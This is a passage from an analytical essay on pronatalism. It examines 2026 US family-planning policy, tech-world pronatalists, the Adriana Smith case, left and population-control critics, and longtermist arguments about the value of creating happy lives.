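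Romania also fits the sequence of steps only in part. The regime started with a ban, rather than turning to one after years of generous family policy had failed, and became harsher when births fell again. It was also a dictatorship, so women could neither vote the policy out nor challenge it in court.

### What the United States had done by late 2026

The Trump administration openly aims to raise the birth rate, and some of its actions make parenthood easier. Reason (2025) lists a February 2025 executive order that sought ways to make IVF cheaper, and a law that puts $1,000 into a savings account for each baby born from 2025 through 2028. In October 2025 Trump announced a plan to encourage employers to cover IVF. None of these measures restricts anyone, but the law that created the accounts also cut Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

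The dispute over contraception centres on Title X, a federal programme that has paid for birth control and other reproductive health care for poorer Americans since 1970. It serves about 2.8 million people a year and cannot pay for abortions. In April 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced new terms for clinics seeking grants, and it updated them in July. Washington (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Overhauling Birth Control Access for the Pronatalist Movement*, reports that the new terms emphasise infertility, endometriosis and "body literacy". They hardly mention contraceptives outside a passage on "overmedicalization", in which the department appears to welcome a decline in their use. In the same article, Amy Friedrich-Karnik of the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, says the change means "prioritizing having babies over reproductive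 autonomy".

The founders of reproductive justice demanded help with infertility in 1994, and such help does not itself threaten reproductive freedom. The danger is that clinics will have less money for contraception, or that those poor women use will lose their grants altogether. White (2026) reports in *Trump admin rule puts reproductive health care for 160K Pa. patients* that, under the new grant process, presidential appointees first check whether each application matches the department's priorities, and applicants cannot appeal. Planned Parenthood Federation of America (2026) sued in July and quoted a White House announcement that this would be the last year its clinics received Title X grants. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump HHS beats lawsuit over grants for family-planning* that a Pennsylvania challenge to the grant policy failed in September.

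These changes fit Oberman's account, but pronatalism is probably not the only motive. O'Brien describes the Pennsylvania case as a dispute over a preference for providers who don't support "gender ideology", which has little to do with birth rates. Resnick (2026), in *Trump Administration Shifts Pregnancy-Prevention Program to Promote Childbearing*, notes that opponents of abortion have long wanted to get rid of Title X. The administration froze some of the programme's grants, restored them, and then proposed a budget with no money for it. Abolishing Title X would also end its infertility care, which a government mainly concerned with births would probably want to keep.

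The department tried something similar with a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that it cancelled existing grants and advertised new ones that gave more weight to fertility tracking and "reproductive goals counseling". In August, federal judge Cooper blocked the new terms while the lawsuit continued. He accepted that the department could decide for itself whether teenage pregnancy is "even … worth preventing at all", but found that it had probably imposed conditions that were unreasonable or that Congress never intended. American courts have already limited one of these changes, which no Romanian court could have done in 1966.

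There is less evidence for an organised campaign to turn women against the pill. Misleading videos about hormonal contraception are common on social media, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that most of the people posting them have no medical training. The contraception researcher Cynthia Harper told the station that wellness influencers' personal stories were "overlapping" with pronatalist ideology and policy. This overlap doesn't establish coordination, since a woman who felt ill on the pill may post about it without any view on the birth rate. Some people do explicitly link contraception to the birth rate. The Contrarian's *Fewer Teen Births Is Good, Unless You're the Patriarchy* quotes Katie Miller, the wife of the White House deputy chief of staff, as saying that hormonal birth control is "killing population growth".

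Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation objected to selective pronatalism, but the foundation itself wants to change how Americans form families. In *The Heritage Foundation's Troubling "Pro-Natalist" Agenda*, Kim (2026) criticises it for blaming feminism for falling fertility and for proposing boot camps and marriage payments. A payment for marrying is still an incentive, but it favours one kind of family, and a single mother who needs the money just as much would get nothing.

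None of these measures bans contraception, but for a woman who can't afford it, losing a subsidised clinic may have much the same effect. This is why Ross insisted that a right needs "enabling conditions". The evidence so far supports the charge that the administration is making contraception harder for poorer women to get, but it doesn't yet show that the government turned to force after trying and failing to help parents.

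### Whether the tech wing supports restrictions

In *Tech Oligarchs and the Rise of Silicon Valley Pronatalism*, the philosopher Maren Behrensen (2025) defines liberal pronatalism as making parenthood easier to choose, for example through parental leave and free childcare. Illiberal pronatalists, by contrast, regard having many children as a duty, so they think in terms of obligations and prohibitions. Behrensen places abortion bans, the removal of health information from government websites and political pressure on clinics in the illiberal "playbook", and argues that tech leaders who support illiberal pronatalism "implicitly endorse these measures".

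The conclusion depends on showing that the tech leaders are illiberal in this sense. Behrensen cites Musk's many children and alleged mistreatment of their mothers, Peter Thiel's investments in fertility technology, and Marc Andreessen's belief that the planet could hold 50 billion people. None of these examples is a call to prohibit anything, and someone can want an enormous population and expect to get it through cheaper housing or artificial wombs.

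Musk's own statements on reproductive freedom are mixed. When Texas banned most abortions in 2021, he wrote that government should rarely impose its will on people, and added that he would rather stay out of politics. In February 2024 he told his followers on X that hormonal birth control causes weight gain and raises the risk of depression and suicide. He was trying to put women off contraception, and his audience made the attempt influential, but he wasn't supporting a ban. He later spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, so he bears some responsibility for what that administration has done to family planning. His spending doesn't show that he endorses those actions, because donors often back a politician for some policies while ignoring or disliking others.

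The Collinses have a personal reason to fear one part of the traditionalist agenda, because a law that treated embryos as persons could outlaw their embryo selection. In *Be Fruitful and Engineer*, an article in the anti-abortion journal Human Life Review, Frankovich (2026) calls pronatalists a "precarious coalition" for related reasons. The couple's use of IVF makes it hard to assume that every tech pronatalist silently approves of whatever the religious right wants, although it doesn't settle their position on abortion or contraception in general, and people with doubts about their allies can still help those allies win.

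### Adriana Smith and Georgia's abortion law

Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old Black nurse and mother, was about nine weeks pregnant when doctors in Atlanta declared her brain-dead in February 2025. The hospital kept her organs functioning for months, over her family's objections, until surgeons delivered the fetus by caesarean section. Her mother said doctors had cited Georgia's LIFE Act, which bans most abortions after about six weeks.

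Jallicia Jolly, an assistant professor of Black studies at Amherst College, and two co-authors present Smith's case as an example of pronatalism in Ms. Magazine's *Who Gets to Procreate and Parent*. They connect it to slavery through the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who wrote that an enslaved woman's children belonged to her owner from conception. Slaveholders profited from births, so they had a pronatalist motive. Jolly and her co-authors see in Smith's case the same assumption that other people may use a Black woman's body to produce a child.

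The case is terrible, but its link to modern pronatalism is weak. Georgia passed the LIFE Act in 2019 to protect fetuses, before the new movement took shape. It is also unclear whether the law required what the hospital did. The state attorney general's office said in May 2025 that nothing in the act requires doctors to keep a brain-dead woman on life support. If the mother's account is right, the hospital may have acted out of fear of an abortion law whose meaning was in dispute, a motive that does not require any concern about the birth rate.

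Gregory (2024), in *From "Don't Say Gay" to Abortion Bans, a New Pronatalism Is Here*, would reject this separation. She regards abortion bans as a form of pronatalism and explains conservative enthusiasm for them by their effects on the labour market. Bans do lead to some births that would not otherwise happen. But if every policy with that effect counts as pronatalist, the word no longer identifies a movement or a motive, and the claim that pronatalism is to blame for abortion bans becomes true by definition. *Threats to Contraception*, a Stanford Law Review essay, traces current pressure on birth control to the consequences of *Dobbs*, claims of parental rights, religious objections and supposed safety concerns. All of these could continue even if nobody worried about population.

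Pronatalism can still make matters worse by bringing abortion bans new supporters, since someone who doesn't believe that a fetus is a person might accept a ban as an answer to population decline. So critics have reason to watch for pronatalist arguments in abortion debates, but blocking pronatalists wouldn't have changed the law that Smith's doctors reportedly cited.

### Can pronatalism respect the choice to have no children?

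Some pronatalists accept the critics' main principle. Lyman Stone, a demographer who has led the Pronatalism Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, holds that pronatalism must respect the right to have no children. This principle rules out restricting abortion or contraception, however low the birth rate falls. Stone's position answers the charge that pronatalism is inherently coercive. It is a weaker answer to Root, who is predicting what politicians will do, because politicians can adopt Stone's concern about birth rates without accepting his limit on policy.

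Writers on the left have tried to separate help for families from right-wing politics. Jacobin's *A Left Response to the Birth Rate Crisis* (2025) urges socialists to answer falling birth rates with "security and freedom over scarcity and coercion". In Britain, Dacombe's *The case for left natalism* (2026) criticizes Reform UK, a right-wing party that promised a "Women and Motherhood Protection Act". She points out that the promised protections already exist in law, and that the party would repeal the Equality Act and with it the right to equal pay for equal work. In her view, social democrats need stronger answers than those offered by the right or by people on the left who explain women's lives mainly by biology.

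The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, published Dutta-Gupta's report *Freedom to Raise Children* in November 2026. Dutta-Gupta observes that American women on average say they want modestly more children than they end up having. He recommends closing that gap through stable jobs, childcare, housing, paid leave and reproductive health care, without trying to change how many children people want. He considers this worthwhile in itself and the most ethical response to worries about declining births.

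This aim would often lead to the same policies as liberal pronatalism. But if every woman had exactly the family she wanted and the birth rate still stayed below replacement, Dutta-Gupta's programme would have succeeded, while a pronatalist would still see a problem and would have to accept it or try to change how many children women want. Current Affairs' *We Should Be Neither 'Anti-Natalist' Nor 'Pro-Natalist'* similarly argues that the state can help people have the families they hope for without taking an official position on how many children they should have.

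Nandita Bajaj, who heads the organisation Population Balance, rejects even progressive forms of pronatalism. In *'Progressive Pronatalism' Is an Oxymoron* (Ms. Magazine, 2025), she argues that feminists who would spend billions to raise birth rates are offering women's choices as "currency to be exchanged for government kickbacks". She thinks such payments suggest that women owe society babies. She wants support for everyone, whether or not they have children.

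Her description doesn't fit most family policy well. A mother who uses a public nursery hasn't sold anything, and her childless neighbour loses no freedom. Root makes a better practical objection in her Spectre essay, which is that a government that funds childcare to raise births has a reason to stop if births don't rise. Merchant and Brown likewise told readers that parental leave and childcare are worth supporting for children's sake. Ma records that Musk responded to the article relaying their views by saying there was "something deeply misanthropic about these people", which is a strange response to a proposal to look after children properly.

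### Critics who want a smaller population

Bajaj also opposes pronatalism because she believes the planet already has far more people than it can support, a view many reproductive-justice writers don't share. In her Ms. essay, she welcomes falling birth rates partly because the world's population is on course to pass 10 billion this century. In *Challenging pronatalism is key to advancing reproductive rights and a sustainable population*, Bajaj and Stade argue that social and environmental organisations have avoided the subject of overpopulation for fear of seeming to support coercion. They consider pressure to have children more widespread than pressure not to, and just as damaging to individual liberty. They want a return to "voluntary, rights-based efforts toward a sustainable population".

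That phrase comes very close to what Sasser calls populationism. In partial answer, Population Balance's *The left's population denialism* accepts that the richest one percent produce more than twice the carbon emissions of the poorest half of humanity, but objects to the idea that overconsumption by the wealthy is the whole explanation. The objection is arithmetically correct, but Sasser's worry about turning women's fertility into an environmental tool remains, however gentle the method.

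The two groups of critics overlap. *Why pronatalism fails the planetary health test* (Delacroix, Temmerman and colleagues, 2026) has 13 authors, including Bajaj and a researcher from the Guttmacher Institute. Bajaj's defence of reproductive autonomy also doesn't depend on her views about overpopulation.

These critics differ most over women who want children and don't have them. Bajaj calls today's falling fertility rates progress towards liberation, which may be true for women who have escaped pressure to marry young and keep having babies. But some women in Sasser's survey planned to have fewer children than they wanted, which also lowers the birth rate without liberating them.

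## Longtermism and the value of having children

Unlike Bajaj, longtermists usually hold that more people would be better, as long as their lives went well. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill brought this view to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), writing that a civilisation twice as large would be "twice as good" if its members were well enough off. Because women would have to give birth to those extra people, feminist critics object that longtermist pronatalism treats childbearing as a means to a larger future.

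### Why longtermists reject the intuition of neutrality

According to the intuition of neutrality, adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Public policy often follows it. The philosopher John Broome, cited in The Economist, observes that nobody counts a person's possible children as part of the value of saving that person's life. British clinical guidelines likewise justify fertility treatment by its benefits for the mother and exclude the value of the child.

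One argument against neutrality compares miserable lives with happy ones. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child who would know nothing but pain, and the reason is the child's own suffering. If suffering counts against creating someone, happiness should presumably count in favour. The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that there is a moral reason to create people who would be well off, but he thinks it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off.

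Broome developed another argument, which MacAskill also uses. Suppose a couple could have no child, conceive now and have a child with severe migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child without them. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, then having no child seems exactly as good as having either child. It follows that the two births are equally good, which is hard to believe. A defender of neutrality can reply that "neither better nor worse" needn't mean "equally good", because some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. This reply avoids the conclusion that the births are equally good, but a policy that slightly injured someone and also led to the birth of a happy stranger might then no longer count as worse than doing nothing, even though no existing person had gained.

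MacAskill concludes that all proposed defences of neutrality face "devastating objections". *A case for voluntary abortion reduction* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this conclusion and his support for a "low but positive critical level", the view that a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a modest threshold.

Much of longtermism depends on whether neutrality is correct. If it is, human extinction is bad for the people who die and for whatever they cared about, but the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. If neutrality is wrong, that loss could outweigh almost everything else.

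*What We Owe the Future* gives two reasons for having children. Children grow up to benefit others by paying taxes, building infrastructure and developing new ideas, and if their lives are good enough, being born is good for them too. MacAskill calls it a mistake to think having children is unethical, and lists parenthood alongside charitable giving and useful work as a way to live a good life. He also writes that governments should not restrict reproductive rights by "limiting access to contraception or banning abortion".

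### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a couple do not want a child. Having one would lower their combined wellbeing by 20 units, and the child would have a life worth 70 units. The birth would affect nobody else.

| View | The birth | The couple's refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total view (add up everyone's wellbeing) | Better by 50, since 70 − 20 = 50 | Wrong, if people must always bring about the best outcome |
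| Neutral view (the child's wellbeing doesn't count in favour) | Worse by 20 | The better choice |
| Total view limited by rights | Better by 50 | Permissible, because the decision belongs to the couple |

With a critical level of 10, the birth would improve the outcome by 40 instead of 50. MacAskill's remarks on contraception and abortion put him close to the rights-limited view, but they concern only what governments may do, not what the couple ought to do.

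The neutral view can still favour the birth if the child would benefit other people. Suppose the child would also give them 30 units through taxes and inventions, which exceeds the couple's loss by 10. Arguments about pensions and labour shortages have this form, and someone can make them without believing that a possible child's happiness matters. In every version of the example, only the couple's right to decide makes it permissible for them to refuse whatever the numbers are.

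### McLaughlin and Chappell on moralism

Alex McLaughlin, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, thinks rejecting neutrality causes problems even if nobody's rights are violated. In a paper on the politics of longtermism, he wrote that it seems to bring "a moralism about procreative choice that is in tension with basic feminist commitments". In his forum post *The No Duty → No Good Fallacy*, Chappell, who proposed the parity principle for genetic selection, quoted the sentence as an example of a common mistake. McLaughlin replied in the comments.

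The mistake Chappell had in mind is arguing that creating happy lives can't be good because everyone would then have to have as many children as possible. By comparison, saving a dialysis patient is plainly good, yet people have no duty to give up a kidney, because that is too much to ask. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, even before anyone has to raise the child or give it up for adoption. The burden on the parents is enough to explain why there is no duty to have children, so there is no need to deny that the child's life would be good.

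McLaughlin replied that he had never mentioned a duty. He used "moralism" to mean evaluating a decision morally when doing so is out of place. A woman deciding whether to have a child might consider her health, her money and what she wants from life. If longtermists are right, there is also a reason to have the child that has nothing to do with these. McLaughlin suspected that feminists would object to this reason even if she were free to ignore it.

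Chappell answered that someone could easily be a feminist and still think there is always some reason to create a good life. McLaughlin conceded that "basic" may have been too strong, but pointed out that moralised views of procreation have helped to keep women subordinate. *Procreative Justice Reconceived* criticises the philosopher Tommie Shelby for moralising about births in poor Black communities, and argues that this gives a flawed picture of the women's lives. It proposes thinking about "reproductive flourishing" instead of reproductive responsibility.

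McLaughlin and Chappell's real disagreement emerged when McLaughlin described longtermism as a view about society's "collective priorities". A movement with that aim, he argued, should want people to think and act as if having children were morally good. Chappell absolutely agreed and said the same of adopting a child or donating a kidney, adding that all of these choices should be entirely up to the individual. He saw nothing worrying in this and didn't think past misuse of a true claim was a reason to reject it. McLaughlin took no position on whether neutrality is true, but he worried about an influential movement teaching people that they do something good by having children.

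Both could be right, since a claim can be true and still do harm when a powerful movement promotes it. The kidney comparison answers the argument about duty well, but it is less convincing on the worry about pressure. A vice president has mocked people without children, and girls grow up hearing that they will regret not having them. People face no similar public pressure to donate a kidney. American transplant hospitals must also provide living donors with an independent advocate, partly because relatives may push them to donate. For childbearing, the nearest equivalent protection is secure access to contraception and abortion. Calling childbirth good is safer where women have that access, which is now under threat in the United States.

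*A case for voluntary abortion reduction* gives McLaughlin's worry some support. The essay applies MacAskill's claims to pregnancy, arguing that people who accept them have significant reasons to support fewer abortions. It rules out coercion and acknowledges the burdens of pregnancy for women. But it recommends that effective altruists suspend support for charities that reduce the number of births, pending an ethical review, and that they emphasise mothers' health instead of family planning. Women could lose access to contraception this way without any ban, as with the changes to Title X.

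One forum essay is weak evidence of what longtermists in general believe, and part of its complaint is that prominent effective altruist organisations were endorsing these charities. A commenter pointed out that, unless fetuses themselves matter morally, the total view gives no more reason to oppose an abortion than any other decision not to have a child. The commenter preferred tax credits and parental leave.

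McLaughlin went too far when he told Chappell that longtermists seem to ignore political theory. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* examines how political values might constrain longtermism as well as support it. Such work could address his worry, but it would have to consider both what governments may forbid and what happens when a movement praises childbearing.

### Whose children, and at whose expense

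Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, objects that MacAskill's limits on government would still allow a state that kept abortion and contraception legal to favour parents whose children it expected to become good taxpayers or inventors. He notes that some IVF policies already take account of parents' "risk factors" for a child's welfare. He also argues that population ethics, the study of how to value changes in who is born and how many, encourages "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices".

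That last complaint is too broad. A reader commenting on the post asked whether, by the same reasoning, environmental ethics encourages an unhealthy interest in what other people buy. Schliesser also draws conclusions from MacAskill's silence, since MacAskill doesn't propose favouring anyone. But there is a real gap, and it comes from MacAskill's argument that children matter because of what they will contribute. On that view, the children whom officials expect to contribute most will seem to matter most. His other reason for having children, that a child's life is good for the child, applies equally to a cleaner's daughter and an engineer's.

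At least one longtermist has applied this reasoning, though to saving lives, not to births. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) cites Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than in poor ones, because people in rich countries were more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that these lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally prioritise worse-off countries. Longtermists could meet Schliesser's objection by adding a rule that family policy must not favour some parents over others because of their children's expected traits or earnings.

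The philosopher Alice Crary makes a more basic objection to the abstract standpoint from which longtermists measure wellbeing in order to compare people across countries and centuries. She argues that this standpoint hides structural injustice, because understanding the wrongs that feminist and anti-racist movements protest against requires knowing the history of those wrongs and the institutions that keep producing them. She therefore thinks philosophers should drop the debate over neutrality, because she sees no coherent abstract question about whether creating more happy people is a moral gain.

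The numerical example shows her worry. The couple lose 20 units between them, but the total would be the same if the woman lost 19 and the man one. It would also be the same whether they disliked the idea of parenthood or lived where mothers routinely lose their jobs. If the cause is job loss, the obvious response is to protect mothers' jobs, but adding up 70 and 20 would not suggest it.

Crary goes too far, though, in saying that the abstract method prevents anyone who adopts it from recognising systematic injustice. Counting can expose injustice as well as hide it. Romania's maternal mortality figures, for instance, are among the best evidence of the harm its abortion ban did to women. A longtermist could also record who bears each burden and why. That would answer part of Crary's objection, but it would require the historical and political knowledge that she says longtermists leave out.

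### Musk and the philosophers

Musk recommended *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022 as "a close match for my philosophy", and critics often treat his pronatalism as longtermism in practice. But his priorities differ from those of longtermist philosophers. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* quotes him as saying population collapse is a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. Crary, a critic of longtermism, reports that longtermists consider misaligned AI and engineered pathogens the most probable threats to humanity's survival. Behrensen grants that not all longtermists are pronatalists but adds that tech oligarchs are often both.

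Longtermists have paid much less attention to falling birth rates. MacAskill mentions depopulation in connection with economic stagnation. In *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area?*, an effective altruist who had heard the Collinses on a podcast asks whether pronatalism ranks anywhere among the movement's causes.

The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, whose research group received Musk's $10 million gift, want longtermists to take the subject more seriously. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears 2023) starts from a diagram in MacAskill's book in which each stick figure stands for 10 billion future people. MacAskill would ideally have drawn five million figures. Geruso and Spears calculate that there would be only three, or 30 billion people, if the world settled permanently at the 2020 American fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. About 120 billion people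 have been born so far, so roughly four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso don't expect population decline to continue until nobody is left, but they argue that a small population would be easier to wipe out. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people it threatens, and a larger population could pay for it more easily. If incomes per person were equal, a 0.1 percent tax on 10 billion people would raise more than a 50 percent tax on 10 million. A smaller population would probably also produce fewer new ideas, which everyone can use once someone has had them. In a 2025 summary of the published chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism*, Geruso explains that the chapter concentrates on these material effects, while their book *After the Spike* also argues that future lives are valuable in themselves.

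Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025) finds the book's population forecast plausible but far from certain, and finds its argument that decline would be disastrous much less convincing. The forecast depends on fertility staying low for centuries, and even if it does stay low, nobody knows what machines will be doing by then. The writer Dave Karpf complains in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that the book makes pronatalist and longtermist arguments without using either word.

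He has a point about the labels, but the economists' policy views differ greatly from Musk's politics. Geruso and Spears call anti-abortion policy harmful and repressive. They say nobody yet knows how to raise fertility much, and that too many men have been "free riding on women's contributions". When they showed the chapter to a colleague in public health, she warned them that supporters of inequality and coercion would use arguments like theirs as cover. They accepted that this could happen, and responded by calling for more research and hoping for policies that support both people who want children and people who don't. That answer is honest, but it doesn't resolve her worry, since they can't control who uses their numbers.

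### A progressive longtermist case for more births

James Hughes, a bioethicist who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, tries to make that hope more specific. In an essay for the institute, first given as a talk in May 2024, he accepts the longtermist premise that future lives matter as much as present ones. But he thinks people know so little about the distant future that they should give effects less weight the further away they are, and none by 2100. Counting only people alive today, he calculates that a benefit in 2035 deserves six times the weight of the same benefit in 2080. Adding babies likely to be born this century reduces the ratio to about four.

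This removes the trillions of possible people from the argument and leaves the interests of people alive this century, who Hughes thinks will be better off if populations age and shrink more slowly. He therefore supports child allowances, generous parental leave, and free childcare, healthcare, school lunches and university. He rejects any restriction of reproductive freedom and wants society to treat parenting as a part-time job that deserves pay.

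Hughes admits that financial incentives have had only marginal effects on birth rates so far, and he doubts that fertility will return to replacement level this century. He thinks no country has paid enough. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because a supporter can always say that any failed programme was too small. He also concedes that automation might let a smaller workforce support everyone well, which would weaken the economic case for more births.

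His argument largely avoids McLaughlin's objection, since it doesn't depend on telling a woman that her possible child's happiness is a reason to have it. He still calls for births partly for other people's benefit, so Sasser's worry about the sexual steward applies to some extent. Paying parents properly makes that worry less serious, because women would no longer be doing the work for praise alone.

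Hughes's defence of reproductive freedom is less secure than it appears, because he values that freedom for its consequences. He allows that in "lifeboat situations" a group might conclude that three of its members have to have children. He clearly regards this as an extreme case, far from any present policy. But someone who took the bleakest population forecasts seriously might decide that humanity was already in such a situation.
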